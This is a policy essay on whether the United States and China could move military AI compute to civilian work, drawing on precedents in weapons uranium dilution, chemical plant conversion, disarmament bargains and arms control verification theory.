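The most successful conversion of weapons material began with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Western officials worried about who might get hold of it. In 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that the United States buy some of it as fuel for power stations. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in February 1993 under which Russia would dilute 500 tonnes, enough for about 20,000 warheads, over 20 years, at 10 tonnes a year for the first five years and 30 tonnes a year after that.

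Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Weapons need about 90 percent and power stations 4 to 5 percent. Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, written while he was an adviser at the US State Department, explains how the Russian plants got from one to the other. Workers milled the metal from weapons into chips, burned it to make an oxide, purified it and turned it into a gas. They then mixed the gas with weakly enriched uranium at 1.5 percent. For a year's 30 tonnes of weapons uranium, they needed 885 tonnes of this blending material:

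share of uranium-235 = (30 × 0.90 + 885 × 0.015) ÷ (30 + 885) = 0.044, or 4.4 percent

The Russian plants diluted the weapons uranium with material they made by enriching waste left over from the Cold War. Natural uranium would have been a simpler diluent, but the fuel would then have contained too much of two other forms of uranium, one highly radioactive and the other a hindrance to the reactor. Making the year's blending material took about 4 million separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort, while the finished fuel contained about 5.5 million. The weapons uranium therefore saved only about a quarter of the effort of making the same fuel from scratch. Timbie concludes that the process made economic sense only as a way of getting rid of weapons material.

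At the opening price of $82.10 per SWU, a full year's deliveries would have earned Russia about $450 million for the enrichment alone. The uranium itself was worth roughly another $225 million.

American officials wanted to be sure that the fuel they bought came from weapons, and Russian officials wanted to know that it went to peaceful uses. American experts could visit the four Russian sites that handled the uranium. They also attached instruments to the outside of the pipes at the point of blending, to measure the enrichment and flow of the two gases going in and the one coming out. Russia had similar rights at the American plant that received the fuel and at five factories that processed it. The American side had made 359 monitoring visits by the time deliveries were 95 percent complete, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete*. *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*,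 by the former Russian officials Pavlov and Rybachenkov, notes that Russia insisted on blending the uranium at home because the exact composition of its weapons uranium was secret.

Trade disputes caused more trouble than verification did. American uranium producers had complained about cheap Soviet imports, and in 1992 the Commerce Department imposed a deposit of 116 percent on them. An exemption covered the enrichment in the fuel but not the natural uranium, so Russia was not paid for a third of what it delivered. By the end of 1998 its deliveries were 9 tonnes behind schedule. The dispute ended in March 1999, after Congress had provided $325 million to buy the natural uranium from two years of deliveries and the two governments had agreed to keep large stocks off the market for a decade. A donation of hundreds of thousands of chips could provoke similar complaints from companies that rent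 out computing power.

The last shipment arrived in December 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013). Russia had turned the full 500 tonnes into about 15,200 tonnes of fuel uranium. For much of the programme, this fuel generated about a tenth of American electricity. Pavlov and Rybachenkov say it supplied about half the fuel used in American nuclear power stations, but the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) says it met about a third of the stations' enrichment needs over the whole programme. Deliveries were small in the early years, which may explain part of the gap. Russia expected to earn $12 billion and may have earned up to $17 billion.

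Russian nationalists called the price robbery and said the sale weakened the country. In 1999 the parliament considered withdrawing but decided against it, partly because Russia would still have an estimated 700 tonnes of weapons uranium. That remaining stock is a good argument for the deal, but it also shows the deal's limits. Russia sold what it didn't need, kept enough for a very large arsenal, and declined to sell more when the 20 years ended. The United States diluted some of its own surplus, but voluntarily. Neither government stopped competing in missiles and warheads, and the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

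### Converting chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for turning a military factory into a civilian one. Members must normally destroy their chemical weapons plants, and Article V, reproduced on the legal website Lewik, lets them ask to convert one only "in exceptional cases of compelling need".

*Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sets out the rules for converting these facilities to civilian use. A government must justify its request, list the buildings and equipment it wants to keep, and explain how it will avoid keeping a standby capability to make weapons. OPCW inspectors visit within 90 days, and the member states then decide together. If they agree, the government must destroy all the specialised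 equipment and remove any features that distinguish the buildings from an ordinary chemical plant.

The converted plant may not make, process or use the warfare agents and closely related chemicals on the treaty's two strictest lists. It needs special permission for other highly toxic products. For ten years, inspectors can enter at any time, look at everything and take samples, and the government must report every year on what the plant does. After that, the organisation's executive council decides how much monitoring should continue.

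According to OPCW (2025), 14 states declared 97 chemical weapons production plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to civilian use. Seven of the converted plants remain under monitoring, according to an undated figure from NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Libya joined the convention in 2004, after the original deadline for conversions had passed, so the members changed the rules to let it convert a plant to make medicines. Inspectors visited two converted plants in Libya in 2024.

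The system has worked well for the plants that governments declared, but finding undeclared ones is harder. Syria joined in 2013, and more than a decade later the inspectors were still trying to establish the full extent of its chemical weapons programme. Most other states that owned chemical weapons had lost interest in them before they signed, so little competition remained that could move elsewhere. The United States and China, by contrast, show no sign of losing interest in military AI.

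### Why chips are easier to turn back

In the successful cases, the owner gave up something that was difficult to get back. With chips, the difficulty almost disappears.

| Asset | What made it civilian or harmless | What going back would take |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Sinking them or breaking them up | Years in a shipyard |
| Weapons uranium | Diluting it and selling it abroad | Enrichment plants and new uranium |
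| Chemical weapons plants | Destroying the specialised equipment | Replacing it without the inspectors noticing |
| Military budgets | One year's spending decision | The next year's decision |
| AI chips | Loading civilian software | Loading military software, within hours |

Dilution alone was only a small barrier to Russia turning the fuel back into weapons uranium. By the standard formula for enrichment, this takes about 36 SWU per kilogram of weapons uranium, roughly a fifth of the work of making it from natural uranium. A warhead's worth, 25 kilograms, would take about 900 SWU, which would have cost around $74,000 at the 1993 price. A state with large enrichment plants could do this easily, but a terrorist group or a country without such plants could not. The deal was nearly irreversible for Russia because the fuel went to the United States and ended up in reactors.

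Civilian AI work can use up a state's computing time, as American power stations used up Russian uranium, but the state keeps the chips. An agreement that transferred only computing time would therefore depend on the state's continued compliance, because it could return the chips to military use at any time.

One approach, based on the chemical weapons rules, is to destroy whatever is specifically military and keep the rest. That works for a factory with corrosion-proof reactors and shell-filling machines. The equivalent parts of a military data centre are its secure rooms, its links to classified networks and its models. A government could remove the rooms and links under inspection and would need time to rebuild them, but it would keep its models. The ten years of inspection would also outlast most of the chips.

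Sending the chips abroad, as Russia did with its fuel, would be a bigger obstacle to military use, but it would also need a cap on new purchases, which the uranium deal did not have.

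## What has persuaded states to give up weapons, and what is on offer for AI

Russia sold weapons uranium it no longer needed, but the United States and China still want their military AI, so they would need better reasons to give it up. Governments that have given up weapons usually had several reasons: the weapon was of little military use or cost too much, they feared that other states would copy it, someone offered a reward or applied pressure, or politics at home favoured the decision.

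### Biological weapons

President Nixon had three of these reasons when he renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ended the Army's programme at Fort Detrick. The most important was their low military value. Germs take days to disable an enemy, drift with the wind and can infect the attacker's own troops. American trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that they could kill over very large areas, but the United States already had nuclear weapons to answer any attack, so germs added little.

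Nixon's advisers also feared that biological weapons would spread. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, argued that germs were a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people, which made them more useful to poor states than to the United States. He warned that those states could learn from American research how to make them. Nixon was also under pressure at home. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah in 1968 after a trial of nerve gas, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon could answer them by giving up biological weapons, which his generals barely wanted.

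President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned development, production and stockpiling but provided no inspectors. The Soviet government signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Soviet officials had reportedly never believed that Nixon had really stopped. Estimates of the programme's workforce reach about 60,000. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

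The United States kept to its decision despite all this because it lost so little by doing so. A state could likewise give up military AI, but only the kinds it would hardly miss. Biopreparat is a more worrying precedent for reallocation because it made real vaccines and medicines as well as weapons. An inspector who checked only for civilian work there would have found plenty and could have missed the weapons program.

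### More computers in return for no more tests

The American weapons laboratories had relied on test explosions to check their designs, and their directors had long resisted a ban on testing. After the last American test, in September 1992, Congress imposed a nine-month halt, and President Clinton extended it in 1993. His administration then offered the laboratories a programme of simulation and experiments called stockpile stewardship. In August 1995, Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear test explosions, on conditions that included funding this programme and keeping the laboratories modern. The plan was to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the programme for ten years.

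Part of the money went to the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in fiscal year 1996. Congress's auditors put its cost at about $5 billion through 2004, or roughly $560 million a year, an eighth of the stewardship budget. The initiative aimed to build a computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second by 2004, and Livermore got one in 2005.

| Computer | Laboratory | Year | Approximate operations per second |
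|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1996 | 1 trillion |
| ASCI White | Livermore | 2000 | 12 trillion |
| ASC Purple | Livermore | 2005 | 100 trillion |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | 2.8 million trillion |

Chips were improving quickly, so faster computers would have come anyway, but the weapons programme would have had a much weaker claim on them if it could still have tested its weapons. Getting a limit on nuclear weapons accepted at home therefore meant giving the military more computing power. France, which stopped testing in 1996, also built a simulation programme with its own supercomputers and a giant laser.

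Clinton did not get everything he wanted for the money. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that simulation could replace testing. The laboratories still kept their programme. The halt in testing lasted for decades without ratification, which suggests that the bargain achieved its main aim.

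A president who wanted the Pentagon to give up data centres would probably face similar demands, but could not openly offer compute as compensation this time. The armed forces might instead ask for larger cloud contracts or more autonomous weapons, and either could give them back most of what they had lost. If the agreement also capped those, the president would have much less to offer.

### South Africa's bombs

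South Africa is the only state known to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It had six bombs and part of a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. His government took them apart, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and revealed the programme only in March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then checked the records and the remaining material.

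The danger that had justified South Africa's bombs was fading. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Soviet Union was withdrawing from the region. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation and the sanctions against apartheid. Some historians add that white leaders did not want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress, though de Klerk's colleagues have mostly played this down. These reasons all appeared within about two years, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

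South Africa kept its weapons uranium, about 220 kilograms, under inspection and used some of it in a reactor that makes medical isotopes. This converted weapons material to civilian use without requiring anything from a rival in return. But South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour to worry about, whereas the United States and China are adversaries, and each has far more AI than any third country.

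### Ukraine's exchange

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were left in Ukraine. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not fire them. It might eventually have gained control of them, but it had no plants for making new warheads and badly needed money and recognition. Mariana Budjeryn argues in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) that the Non-Proliferation Treaty made keeping the warheads much more damaging for Ukraine, because other countries would have treated it as an outlaw just as it was trying to establish itself as a state.

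In January 1994, Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that within ten months Russia would send Ukraine fuel for its nuclear power stations containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. To get Russia started, the United States advanced it $60 million, to be deducted from later payments under the 1993 uranium deal. The United States also promised Ukraine several hundred million dollars in aid. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

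Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, not to use force against it, and to consult each other if questions arose about those commitments. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantee" might have implied that the United States would fight for Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and President Putin suggested that year that Ukraine's revolution had produced a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

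The parts of the deal that the parties could exchange in instalments worked well. Ukraine received fuel as it gave up warheads, and either side could have stopped if the other did. The security promise, however, had to last for decades after Ukraine had handed over its last warhead and had nothing left to withhold. The United States and Britain broadly met their obligations under the memorandum, but it required very little of them.

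### Libya's decision

Colonel Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March, when they invaded Iraq. In October they had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Sanctions had hurt the economy for years, and the nuclear programme had produced very little, with much of the equipment still in boxes. Gaddafi was therefore under pressure to give up the programmes, could expect a reward for doing so, and would lose little of value.

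In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argue that the threats worked partly because the two governments demanded only a change of policy, not Gaddafi's removal. In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004, and Western oil companies came back. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, NATO countries intervened with air strikes to protect civilians and helped the rebels win. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's government had already said in March that the 2003 bargain was a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it.

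Libya was so far from having a nuclear bomb in 2003 that Gaddafi probably would not have had one by 2011. But his overthrow and death that year still affect what other leaders expect to happen if they disarm.

### What scholars infer about such promises

Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, calls this difficulty the *assurance dilemma*. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it, but the military power that makes the threat believable also makes it easy to attack the target after it gives in. Rupal Mehta finds in *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) that states are most likely to abandon nuclear programmes when they get rewards and also face a possible attack. The two arguments are compatible, since a bargain can be attractive when a government signs it and still go badly later.

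The record since then gives a government little reason to trust American promises in particular. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, and President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. War followed in 2026, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear sites and force it to negotiate the programme away have not so far succeeded.

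Unlike Ukraine or Libya, neither the United States nor China would be disarming in front of a much stronger power. Each would keep its nuclear weapons and most of its compute, and could rearm if the other cheated. In return, each would gain the other's restraint, which is harder to deliver in instalments than reactor fuel but easier to withdraw. Ukraine's experience therefore supports small, matched steps, perhaps more than it supports rejecting any bargain.

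### How far the same motives apply to military AI

The weapons that states gave up nearly always had low military value, and neither the US nor China thinks that is true of AI. Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one and cited the strikes on Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than their opponents.

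The fear that weapons will spread is a more promising motive. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them to agree on a list of leading dangers, such as uncontrollable AI agents and hackers who work for no government, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. This resembles the concern in 1969 that cheap germ weapons would spread. But Nixon could slow that spread by stopping American research on germ weapons. Hackers can already download capable models that companies have released, and moving an army's chips to hospitals would not change that.

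Cost currently discourages restraint. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He was talking about civilian AI, and moving military compute to civilian use would not obviously hurt companies' shares. But he may still see any agreement on compute as a threat to the industry.

The US and China can put pressure on each other, but not the kind that Libya faced. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such pressure seems to have led China to make more of its own chips.

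### Access to chips as a reward

Advanced chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer. In 2025 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for the most powerful AI. He aimed to regulate dangerous development and did not ask anyone to move military computing power, but negotiators could adapt the idea so that China received chips for civilian data centres as it transferred military chips to civilian use.

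The United States has in effect already tested Chinese demand for its AI chips, without asking for any military concession. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell.

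The H200 does 8-bit arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100 and has more memory, so the approved chips come to roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is the top of the estimated range for the AI Arsenal, the Pentagon's whole planned fleet. If China had wanted chips above all else, it could have bought about as much compute as the American armed forces plan to own.

Allowing H200 sales to China achieved very little. China had agreed in January to import several hundred thousand of the chips, but Nvidia had delivered none to the ten approved companies by about May, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which was encouraging them to buy Chinese chips. The government was also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200s, since they had to pass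 through American territory for Washington to collect its share. The Straits Times reported that on 20 November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. Nvidia had said that week that it was no longer shipping H200s.

Bessent's remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was defending the administration's chip policy and Nvidia said licensing had taken more than half a year. The 3.4 million chips in the applications suggest Chinese companies wanted far more than they got, and some were renting advanced chips abroad. The Chinese government restrained them. A government may also refuse a second-best chip but accept the best one. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in December 2025 that China would not accept degraded chips and that he did not know whether it would take even the H200, according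 to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025).

A larger problem is that the United States keeps changing its policy. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* says the administration announced a ban on Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in April 2025 and lifted it in July. China's internet regulator then told companies not to buy the chip. The H200 decision came in December, and new limits on remote access followed eleven months later. A Chinese planner would be unwise to close military data centres in return for a supply that Washington might cut off the next year. Delivering the chips in matched batches, as was done with Ukraine's fuel, would reduce the risk, because China would keep those it had already received.

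American officials, by contrast, would worry that the chips would help China's armed forces. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. The Pentagon says all four companies have ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for nearly a third of the approved chips. Under a reallocation agreement, China could give 100,000 military chips to a university, receive 200,000 American ones for its cloud companies, and end up with more computing power available in a war.

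Renting out computing capacity in a third country might be safer than selling chips, since the host could watch how customers used the chips and cut off their access. But customers would depend on the host and on Washington, and the Commerce Department has just restricted this kind of access.

Chips would probably be a stronger incentive for countries that cannot make them. Most of those countries have little military compute to give up, so the bargain would resemble Atoms for Peace.

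### Who would support or oppose it at home

Nvidia and AMD want to sell chips to China, and have had some success in Congress. In December 2025 lawmakers left a measure limiting such sales out of the annual defence bill, Bloomberg reported. The companies would therefore welcome the chip sales in a chips-for-restraint bargain. They have less reason to care about its limits on military use, because a chip sold to a hospital earns them as much as one sold to an air force. They would object to a cap on total purchases.

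Cloud companies might gain if the armed forces gave up their own machines, since the Pentagon would have to rent more computing power. But they would fight a limit on contracted compute, as would companies such as Palantir, whose software needs computers regardless of who owns them. The commands that use the software would probably resist hardest, followed by the weapons laboratories.

Those likely to benefit from a transfer are not organised to push for it. Universities and hospitals would each gain a little, years later, and may not know that military chips could help them. An administration that wanted their support would need to name the recipients early, which did not happen at Fort Detrick.

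Members of Congress have been more interested in controlling AI than in who gets the computers. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills in June to preserve human responsibility in weapons systems and protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads. Neither has passed. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development altogether. Either idea could leave the AI Arsenal's budget unchanged. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's disclosure of the chip approvals has made it harder for any president to offer China more chips.

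Less is publicly known about the bargaining inside China. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers benefit when Beijing tells companies to buy local, while Alibaba, Tencent and their competitors would probably prefer Nvidia's chips. The armed forces want more AI. An agreement that brought in American chips would help the internet companies and hurt the chipmakers, and so far the government has mostly sided with the chipmakers.

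### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Both governments published this agreement, which makes it firmer than anything they have since agreed on military AI. Neither had to give up any equipment, because neither was planning to let a computer launch its missiles.

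Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two sides published separate lists of results. The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), has one item on AI, under which the countries would set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits, meet again in November, and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The ministry adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

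The White House's list includes the same dialogue and channel. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which largely reproduces that list, also includes two points missing from the Chinese one. It reports that Trump had advocated three-way arms control talks with Russia and China, and that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

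Neither list mentions chips, computing power, military budgets or moving anything to civilian use. The dialogue is an unlikely forum for those subjects. It belongs to the trade consultations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Neither man runs a defence ministry or could offer up its computers. In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

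Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent gave two different rules, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would require a person to take part in every decision to fire at an incoming drone, while the second would let software fire at thousands of drones by itself as long as a person had ordered the operation. The Chinese account is vaguer. *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Xi called for more communication so that AI always stays under human control, but it mentions no rule for armed forces. There is no joint text, so each military can follow the version it prefers.

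For this reason, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed that the two countries agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who take part in a long-running unofficial dialogue between the two countries, published their ideas before the September summit. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. The proposals don't include a cut in compute, and neither government has endorsed them.

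In a joint declaration in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. The declaration did not mention talks on reducing arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused such talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of America and Russia. It could make a similar objection to equal percentage cuts in military compute, since America has a larger civilian reserve.

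### What confidence-building means

Lonergan, in the defence magazine *War on the Rocks* (2026), argues that the September steps are *confidence-building measures* rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that let rivals see more of each other's activities and talk in a crisis, so that they are less likely to start a war by accident. In Lonergan's view, the September steps are not arms control because they would not hold back AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and nobody would verify or enforce them.

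After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and they used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships. Governments find such steps easier than treaties because they are not binding and, in the American case, do not need Congress's approval, as Lawfare points out. For the same reason, they are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

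Lonergan thinks AI makes an incident channel worthwhile, and cites a case from the spring of 2026. During the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI reportedly came close to starting a war between the United States and China. A hotline could help with such an error within minutes. Cutting either side's military compute by a third would not obviously have prevented it, since writing one false report takes very little computing.

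Other analysts are also hopeful about modest steps. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks there may be more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on others in either field, partly because older nuclear arms control arrangements are failing. New START, the last American–Russian nuclear treaty, has expired, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document. CNAS (2026) considers military AI the most promising subject for talks between Washington and Beijing, because both want to avoid unintended escalation, but expects talks at best to stop AI from setting off a crisis.

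### Talks among many countries

The wider talks have also focused on how armed forces use AI. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. These documents are voluntary statements of principle.

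Government experts at the United Nations have spent years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one country can block a decision. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and said that states must ban them, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). A ban would remove one use of military AI but would not affect the data centres.

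None of these processes has produced a commitment to limit military compute or move it to civilian work. A confidence-building measure could still prepare for one. Under the Vienna Document, governments exchanged information every year on their forces and defence plans, including budgets. The United States and China could similarly tell each other how many chips their armed forces own and how much computing capacity they reserve from companies. Negotiators would need China's figures before they could say what it should cut.

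## How compliance could be checked and how fast a state could turn back

If two governments declared their military compute and promised to move part of it to civilian work, each would want to know what the other's machines were doing. A foreign inspector might have to tell apart two data centres with identical buildings, power lines and sets of 10,000 H100 chips, one used by chemists to search for new drugs and the other by officers to plan air strikes.

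Electricity use would help very little in checking whether chips had moved to civilian work. Ten thousand H100s draw up to 7 megawatts before cooling, so a meter could confirm roughly how many chips were running. It might also distinguish training from inference, because demand for inference rises and falls, but armies and drug companies do both. Counting the chips would confirm how many a state had, but not what it used them for.

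Network traffic is more informative. A cable to a military network would reveal that a data center was being used to plan strikes, and a constant inflow of satellite images might too. But operators encrypt most of their traffic, and a state could route it through an ordinary company first. Software logs would list which models ran, for how long and for whom. Accurate logs would show whether the work was military, but the operator keeps them and could falsify them, and military and civilian data centers might run the same general-purpose language model.

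An inspector could be sure whether a data center was doing military or civilian work only by reading the work itself, such as a military planner's questions about bridges or a chemist's questions about proteins. But the inspector would then learn the military's targets or a company's unpatented drug candidates, so neither owner would allow it.

A state that meant to cheat would show the inspector only the drug laboratory, and could do a little military work there too. One percent of the cluster, or 100 chips, running a 200-billion-parameter model at 40 percent of peak speed, could produce about 8 million 1,000-token answers a day, far more than any planning staff could read.

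### Why some technologies are easier to limit than others

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difficulty of inspection to two properties of a technology. One is *distinguishability*, or how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilians develop it in the same way, where they deploy it, and how quickly a state can convert the civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, catching a cheat requires more inspection.

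*Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. It tends to increase as the technology gets cheaper. When integration is high, each inspection reveals more. An inspector looking for armed drones in a factory may also learn how the state makes its other drones, what else is in the building, and which civilian factories could produce weapons in a war.

| | Low integration | High integration |
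|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles (long-range rockets since 1970) | States avoid or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone": states need inspections they can't tolerate (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of these changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. Five episodes fall in the dead zone, and only one of them produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Of the other 24, 21 produced agreements, although the victors of a war imposed three of these on the losers.

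The history of rockets shows how much it can matter whether states can tell each other's military and civilian technology apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and weapons, so American officials wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the weapons were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads, so American analysts could tell the two apart from a distance. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

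Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

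Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory. That is a good record, but they classified both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and some of the cases are weak evidence. Motor vehicles, for example, count as a dead-zone technology with no agreement, though it's hard to see why any state would have wanted one.

AI is not one of the 24 technologies tested. The study left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, because states gain so little from limiting these together that including them would have made the theory look better supported than it is. The conclusion places AI in the dead zone by inference, on the expectation that signs of military use will be hidden in source code and that any internal inspection would expose other military systems and commercial products. This reasoning is plausible,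 but AI resembles the excluded technologies at least as much as the tested ones.

One proposal is to limit what states do with AI, since outsiders can often see the effects of an action. But other states can then respond only after the damage is done.

### Transparency and security

Vaynman had earlier studied the underlying trade-off with Andrew Coe, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Their model starts from the fact that a state can reassure a rival only by opening itself up, and that what the rival sees may also help it to attack. An agreement can work only if:

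transparency needed to detect cheating ≤ transparency that the state can safely allow

An agreement can work if a rival can see enough to detect cheating without seeing more than the owner can safely reveal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs 3 units of transparency to detect cheating on missile silos, satellites provide 4, and the owner can safely allow 6. An agreement on silos then works. If the rival needs 9 units to know what a data centre is computing, and the owner can safely allow only 2, an agreement on data centres fails, even if both governments would be better off with it. Most technical proposals for AI try to design inspections that reveal less, which would reduce the harm to the owner.

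### Which parts of AI an outsider can tell apart

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies the theory to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, rates how easily an outsider could distinguish military from civilian use at each stage. The ratings are "very low" for algorithms, "low" for training data, "low/medium" for compute, "medium" for software built on a model, and "high" for the hardware that a model controls.

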